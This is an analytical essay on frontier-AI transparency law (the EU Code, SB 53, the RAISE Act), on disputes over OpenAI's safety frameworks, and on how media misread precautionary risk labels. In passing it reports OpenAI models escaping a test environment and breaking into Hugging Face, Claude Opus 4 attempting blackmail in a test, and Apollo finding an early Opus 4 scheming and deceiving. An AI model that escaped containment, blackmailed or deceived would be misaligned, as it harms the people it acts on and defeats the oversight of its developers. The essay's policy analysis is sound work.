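The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days after release, but only if it first sends an interim version that contains the reasons for proceeding. One report may cover several models if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others.

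The public is entitled to much less. Under Commitment 10, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary", which under Measure 10.2 means as far as publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A signatory may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer compared with one it has already assessed.

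The Code therefore requires a public summary only conditionally and sets no deadline for it. When a summary is required, it must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it need not include the reasons for proceeding. A signatory could fully explain a release to the AI Office and give the public only scores and a list of safeguards.

Confidentiality lets a company show the AI Office weapons scenarios that it couldn't safely publish, and lets the Office compare several companies' arguments. But it also keeps harmless parts of the reasoning from the public, such as who approved the release or how large a margin the company used. A signatory has already written these down, so publishing them would take little extra work.

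### Enforcement by the AI Office

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office may request documents, obtain access to models, order changes and, in serious cases, ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Heron's developer had a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

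The AI Office's first steps were mostly preparatory. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time, and the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

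These channels are of limited use to someone who has only read a system card. The complaint tool is for AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. The channels that cover general-purpose models are for people who work with the developers and for businesses that build on the developers' models.

The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it asks a company to clarify its methods, and uses its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns. This is sensible while the science is unsettled, but if a company quietly improves a justification the Office found weak, outsiders may never learn of the problem. The Office's capacity is also a limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least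 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) has the bill's text and official digest.

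Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. The law doesn't set the thresholds or define how much risk is too much. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

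The transparency report is due by the time the company deploys a new or substantially modified model. Any frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large one must add "summaries" of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took under its framework.

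The company may put all this in its system card, so readers shouldn't expect to find a separate document.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It doesn't apply to statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances".

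A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe to readers the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

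Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish or update a framework as an example of a violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### Does SB 53 require reasons for a release?

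Suppose Heron's developer includes this in its system card: "We assessed biological risk under our framework, using a written test and a trial with volunteers. Heron scored 70, above our alert threshold, and volunteers with Heron completed five of ten steps instead of three. One outside laboratory reviewed the trial. We treated Heron as above our capability threshold and added a filter."

This passage summarises the assessment, its results, the outside involvement and the steps taken. It probably meets the four requirements for that risk if the rest of the card is equally complete, but it doesn't explain why the filter is good enough or why the benefits of release are worth the remaining danger. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* similarly describes the reports as summarising capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, outside evaluations and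 mitigation measures, and doesn't mention reasons for deployment.

The requirement to summarise "other steps" does not clearly require a company to explain its reasoning. One could argue that it does, because the framework must describe how the company reviews risks when it decides to deploy. But a company could report that its safety committee reviewed the evidence and approved the release, without explaining why.

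SB 53 can still indirectly require a company to explain its decisions. The company must comply with its own framework, so if it promises in the framework to publish its reasoning, breaking that promise violates state law. OpenAI and Anthropic both make such promises in their main policies. The promises carry more legal weight if they are part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave them out.

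### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and presented it as its framework for SB 53. It describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces risks from hacking, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from sabotage by AI systems or loss of control over them. It also sets out capability tiers and covers model weight security and incident response. Anthropic continued to describe its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary safety policy that could go beyond what the law requires.

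Having two documents lets a company make ambitious commitments in one without risking a penalty each time it falls short, but outsiders then have to check which promises appear in which document. If Anthropic promised something only in its voluntary policy, breaking that promise would not by itself breach SB 53's duty to comply with a framework. Anthropic also wouldn't have to publish a legal justification for changing the voluntary policy, although it keeps a public changelog.

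The false-statement rule narrows this gap, because Anthropic could be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it was describing. OpenAI also has two documents, and press coverage is less clear about whether the older one, the Preparedness Framework, is binding. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but Nolan's July article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Both can be right, because a company writes its policy voluntarily but must comply with whatever it adopts as its legal framework.

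### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly enacted a different kind of law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer defending a release in court would have had to argue that the risk was reasonable, which is the part of a deployment decision that developers explain least.

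Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

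| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results | Signatories publish a high-level summary where necessary | Summaries with each new frontier model | Similar to California |
| Follow own framework | Yes, for signatories | Yes | Yes |
| Justify a particular release | Yes, for signatories, to the AI Office | Only if the framework promises it | No general duty |
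| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned the duty to follow a framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law.

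OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the designation more clearly than OpenAI explained its first one in biology. Past severe attacks had required skill at finding flaws, the ability to carry out a whole attack, and consistency. OpenAI chose a test for each and considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that failed any of them was below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

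An outsider can understand this rule but can't apply it, because OpenAI didn't publish the pass marks. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had lacked the necessary consistency. OpenAI tested consistency with three attempts at each of 34 web applications, or 102 attempts in total. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%, a difference of about three attempts. If the pass mark lay between those scores, the change of designation depended on a difference that chance could easily produce.

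Simulated network attacks gave stronger evidence of improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. However, the new model completed none of Irregular's own multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model as "materially similar" to its predecessors and the High designation as a conservative posture for deployment. Given this mixed evidence, a precaution was reasonable.

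The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that followed from the precaution, though it did not object to the precaution itself. For models that are High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework calls for protections against misalignment during large-scale use inside the company. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these protections.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In a note in the system card, it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing substitute tests and the judgment of its Safety Advisory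 Group. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the framework's wording looked ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, and that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy when a less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

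OpenAI applied its burden of proof inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability, while admitting that it had no robust tests or thresholds for measuring it. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have applied the safeguards.

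Other parts of the system card also raise doubts. OpenAI thought the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. These findings make it harder to assume that the model lacks long-range autonomy, though neither shows that it could secretly carry out a long plan against its developer.

OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. Its defence against the Midas claim therefore depended heavily on its reading of one clause. If the clause covered every High cybersecurity model, the existing monitoring would probably not have satisfied it.

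SB 53's good-faith exception would help OpenAI with only part of such a case. The exception covers false or misleading statements, so it would protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied if OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed its own reading of the Preparedness Framework. It does not cover the separate duty to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what the Preparedness Framework required, assuming it was the framework that counted under the law.

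OpenAI described the note as a clarification and promised to make the wording explicit in a later version of the framework. If the note materially changed the rule, OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days. Without this requirement, a developer could release a model first and then use the documentation to change what its promises mean.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which may choose and change their own plans but must follow them and be honest about them.

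### The lawsuit after the Hugging Face attack

The disagreement over autonomy resumed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnston argued that models able to do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI can't use its February argument for those models after the attack, but the attack doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

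*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. SB 53 requires companies to report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

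California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of the incidents it knew about. The state claims that the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a prosecutor with legal powers had trouble getting much beyond what any outsider can read.

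The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state still has to prove this. Because the unfair competition law covers misleading business statements in general, the state can challenge a developer's safety claims without first showing that they are part of an SB 53 framework.

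## How have precautionary designations been misread?

Developers can mislead the public about a model's risks, but reporters, campaigners and other readers have also turned careful statements into claims the developers never made. A precautionary designation is easy to misreport because it means only that the model *may* have crossed a capability threshold, and the threshold describes what the model could do *without* safeguards.

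Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, thinks there is a 10% chance that it has crossed the threshold. As in the earlier example, a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss of 200 units, and the safeguards would prevent 80% of it. Each misreading changes one or both of these percentages:

| How a reader takes the label | Chance that Heron is over the threshold | Share of the loss prevented | Expected loss |
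|---|---|---|---|
| As the developer meant it | 10% | 80% | 4 |
| Heron has crossed the threshold | 100% | 80% | 40 |
| The public product has Heron's full abilities | 10% | 0% | 20 |
| Both of these mistakes | 100% | 0% | 200 |
| The safeguards make Heron safe | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| The danger is only marketing | 0% | Irrelevant | 0 |

A reader who misses both conditions overestimates the expected loss fiftyfold. Readers who either trust the label completely or dismiss it completely estimate the loss as zero.

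### "May have reached" becomes "has reached"

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it gave the agent a High label but wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next day, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, wrote in Fortune that the label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. This is how OpenAI defines the threshold, but Nolan presented it as a finding about the agent. Further down, Nolan reported that the company lacked definitive evidence and quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who wrote "we can't say for sure". Readers who stopped after two paragraphs would have missed this doubt.

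The headline is easier to defend than the sentence about novices. Experts had found that the agent could greatly help people with laboratory experience, so it arguably had some ability to aid such work.

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has a firm headline, but its first sentence says the model "might raise" the risk. The article then reports that OpenAI was treating the agent as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI used those words in a sentence about its lack of evidence. The phrase "could potentially" kept the meaning roughly right, but the article left out the reason for the doubt. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* opens with the same partial quotation but gives OpenAI's full sentence a few paragraphs later.

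Policy writers have dropped the qualification too. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group ARI wrote that multiple companies "have stated their frontier models pose updated risks of enabling biological threats". The paper links to Perrigo's TIME article about Claude Opus 4, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, in which Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

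ARI's sentence is imprecise but not false, because a possible harm is still a risk, and ARI wrote elsewhere in the paper that advanced systems "may pose" catastrophic risks. The non-profit NTI conveyed the full meaning briefly, explaining that OpenAI "believes there is a risk that Agent could meaningfully help novices" and was taking a precautionary approach.

Two reference sites also kept the qualification. Longterm Wiki's summary of Anthropic's Opus 4 announcement describes a "precautionary activation" of the safeguards. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography records that Anthropic "was unable to rule out" the relevant uplift.

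### Ability without safeguards is taken for the public product

Google's critical levels and OpenAI's High label both describe a model without its safeguards, so a model can reach either and still pose little risk to the public if the safeguards work well.

News reports often replace "capability" with "risk". A month before ChatGPT Agent's release, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its next models to reach "a high level of risk" under its framework. After the release, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* called the agent "a high bio-risk tool".

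*OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Agent* (Chien, 2025), an article on the technology site Notebookcheck, warned in its headline of "a higher risk of financial theft and bioweapon creation". The two parts of that warning rest on different kinds of evidence. In OpenAI's tests, the agent, after safety training, refused high-stakes financial tasks such as transferring money between accounts 89% of the time, compared with 98% for an earlier product, Operator with o3. This result describes the trained model's behaviour, although making a transfer that a user asked for isn't theft. The bioweapon part presumably comes from the High designation, which concerns the unprotected model.

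What the model can do without safeguards still matters to the public, because safeguards can fail. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on the agent and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. Transformer also warned that AI systems may present "a serious biorisk if safeguards aren't applied". This warning is alarming, but it isn't a misreading, because it keeps both the "may" and the condition about safeguards.

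Some users of Gemini 4 Argon did get a version with fewer protections. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google first gave the model to a select group of trusted security specialists. A description of Argon's hacking capabilities without guardrails described the version these specialists used, but it would have misled the ordinary customers who got the model two weeks later.

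### A safeguard level is taken for a finding of danger

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution, announcing that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" them. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered the model "so powerful" that it was classifying it as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" The article doesn't mention the precaution, so it presents a set of protections as a finding about the model's risk.

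The American Bazaar then repeated the mistake, describing Opus 4 in much the same words as Axios but changing "Level 3" to "a level three risk". It also included Kaplan's comments from TIME, so its readers at least learned that Anthropic was unsure.

Garrison Lovely's post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accuses Anthropic in its subtitle of releasing "a model it classified as risky". Much later in the post, Lovely reported that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. This matters for Lovely's complaint about ASL-4, because Anthropic's deadline for defining that level depended on whether it had reached ASL-3.

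Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons* linked Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards to the wrong danger. It described a test in which Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, then reported that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response". But the ASL-3 deployment measures are aimed only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Axios made this distinction, writing that Level 3 was largely about weapons and that the blackmail was a separate concern. Xataka On's version could falsely reassure readers that the new safeguards had dealt with the blackmail.

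Other outlets handled the uncertainty better. The headline of Perrigo's TIME article describes what Anthropic did, which is true whether or not the model is dangerous, and the article's first sentence uses "might". Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) opens by treating the new safety level as a sign of how "potentially dangerous" AI has become, but its next paragraph explains that Anthropic could not "clearly rule out" the danger. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* reported that Opus 4 "has not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls". This wording is slightly too reassuring, because Anthropic had neither confirmed nor ruled out that need.

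### The label is taken for a certificate of safety

In June 2025, BGR wrote that Claude 4 had stronger guardrails "to prevent the AI from helping anyone create bioweapons". This is a mild misreading, since "to prevent" could describe an aim rather than a result. But Anthropic's aim was narrower than the quote suggests, because it did not try to block every jailbreak or single facts that anyone can look up.

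Kaplan acknowledged these limits in TIME and did not claim that the system was perfect. He said that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was "not trying to block every single one of those misuses". An outside researcher had already earned $25,000 for reporting one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic fixed.

A developer's promise not to release unsafe models can encourage the same mistake. BGR quotes OpenAI's commitment to hold back a High model until "we're confident the risks have been sufficiently mitigated". In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Helen King told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that the company would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate mitigations, and that it had not reached that point. Three months later, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical level for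 weapons, and released it with safeguards. Google may well have kept King's promise, but it also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. A release under such a promise is evidence that the developer is confident, but outsiders still have reason to check whether that confidence is justified.

### How far are the documents to blame?

OpenAI uses its High label both for models it has found to have High capability and for models it classifies that way as a precaution, and often the verb "treat" is the only hint of the difference. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* card introduces the first Instant model "that we are treating as High capability" in biology and cybersecurity, and a reader can't tell from that phrase whether OpenAI had found the capability or was being cautious.

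OpenAI's own staff haven't always kept the distinction either. In a post quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, OpenAI researcher Barak called ChatGPT agent "the first model we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk". IBTimes UK's use of "classified" is understandable, since Barak had already used the same verb.

Readers can make a similar mistake with Anthropic's numbered levels, because a number on a rising scale looks like a danger score. In the introduction to its Opus 4 system card, Anthropic mentions the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but not the doubt that led to it.

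Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives its conclusion about weapons capabilities on page 31 and its results on how well the safeguards catch weapons requests on page 57. Someone who reads only the conclusion learns about the model's ability but not how well the safeguards keep the public from using it.

But unclear documents can't explain all the errors. The short summary on OpenAI's website puts the High label and the lack of definitive evidence in consecutive sentences. Nolan, Semafor and Transformer all had access to it, but only Transformer quoted both sentences together. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the errors either, since RTTNews included the qualification in a brief news item.

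The misreading is worst in headlines. Nolan and Semafor both made firmer claims in their headlines than in their articles. Perrigo's headline was of ordinary length and avoided the problem by reporting the safeguards instead of the danger. Developers could help by announcing "extra safeguards while we investigate" rather than a level or a grade.

These articles are examples, so they can't show how common each mistake is or what readers remember. Samadi studied how developers turn evidence into public safety claims, not how the public understands those claims. Researchers could test public understanding directly by describing the same model to one group as "High capability" and to another as "treated as High because we are unsure", then asking both how likely the model is to help a novice make a weapon.

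### Are the warnings just marketing?

Some critics think AI companies' release documents are mainly advertising, which could be true even if no one lied. A company that warns its model might help build a weapon also tells investors that the model is very capable. The company chooses the label itself, using evidence that outsiders can't fully see, and "cannot rule out" is hard to disprove. Reporters then spread the flattering part. Axios attributed the Level 3 classification to how "powerful" Opus 4 was, and Techzim opened its article with the same adjective.

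A company can also attract attention by restricting access, while giving up little. On 30 September 2026, Digital Journal ran an AFP report, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), that Google would withhold Argon from the public "for now". In Google's launch post that day, Kavukcuoglu described the model as "rolling out soon", and the public got it 13 days later. The delay may have given defenders useful time to find and fix flaws, but announcing it also produced a headline suggesting the model was too worrying to release.

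The suspicion is most reasonable in cybersecurity, where the dangerous ability is also part of what the company sells. Google advertised Argon for cyber defence and, according to Kovacs, announced that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. In biology, the precautions make the product worse for some of the people most likely to pay for it.

A company that wanted only publicity could have expressed concern without adding safeguards that might drive customers to a competitor. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add "moderate" computing costs to normal use and occasionally to affect legitimate requests. Shortly before Opus 4 launched, when Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, Kaplan told TIME that "we really don't want to impact customers". According to Transformer, OpenAI ran extra checks on all biology prompts to ChatGPT agent.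 This evidence doesn't rule out a marketing motive, though, because "moderate" is too vague a cost estimate to compare with the value of the attention.

The companies have also passed up chances to make their models sound dangerous. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under its standard protections, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High for hacking, and Google withdrew its doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The titles of Google's two main posts about Argon don't mention weapons. In those titles, Kavukcuoglu promises "frontier intelligence", and Dragan and Popa describe developing the model "responsibly and safely".

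Anthropic even published outside advice that was unlikely to help promote its model. Axios reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that an early version of Opus 4 schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had encountered, and recommended against releasing that version, even within Anthropic.

A commercial motive is a reason to discount a company's claims, but it doesn't make them false. The database AI for Less Suffering scores Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement slightly below its usual 0.90 for primary documents because of "implicit marketing incentives", but accepts that Anthropic activated the safeguards it described. A company's judgment that its model might be dangerous deserves a larger discount because it is harder to verify. But OpenAI's warning about ChatGPT agent is harder to dismiss altogether, because SecureBio's virologists, who don't work for OpenAI,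 found that the agent gave users a clearer path to harm than earlier models had.
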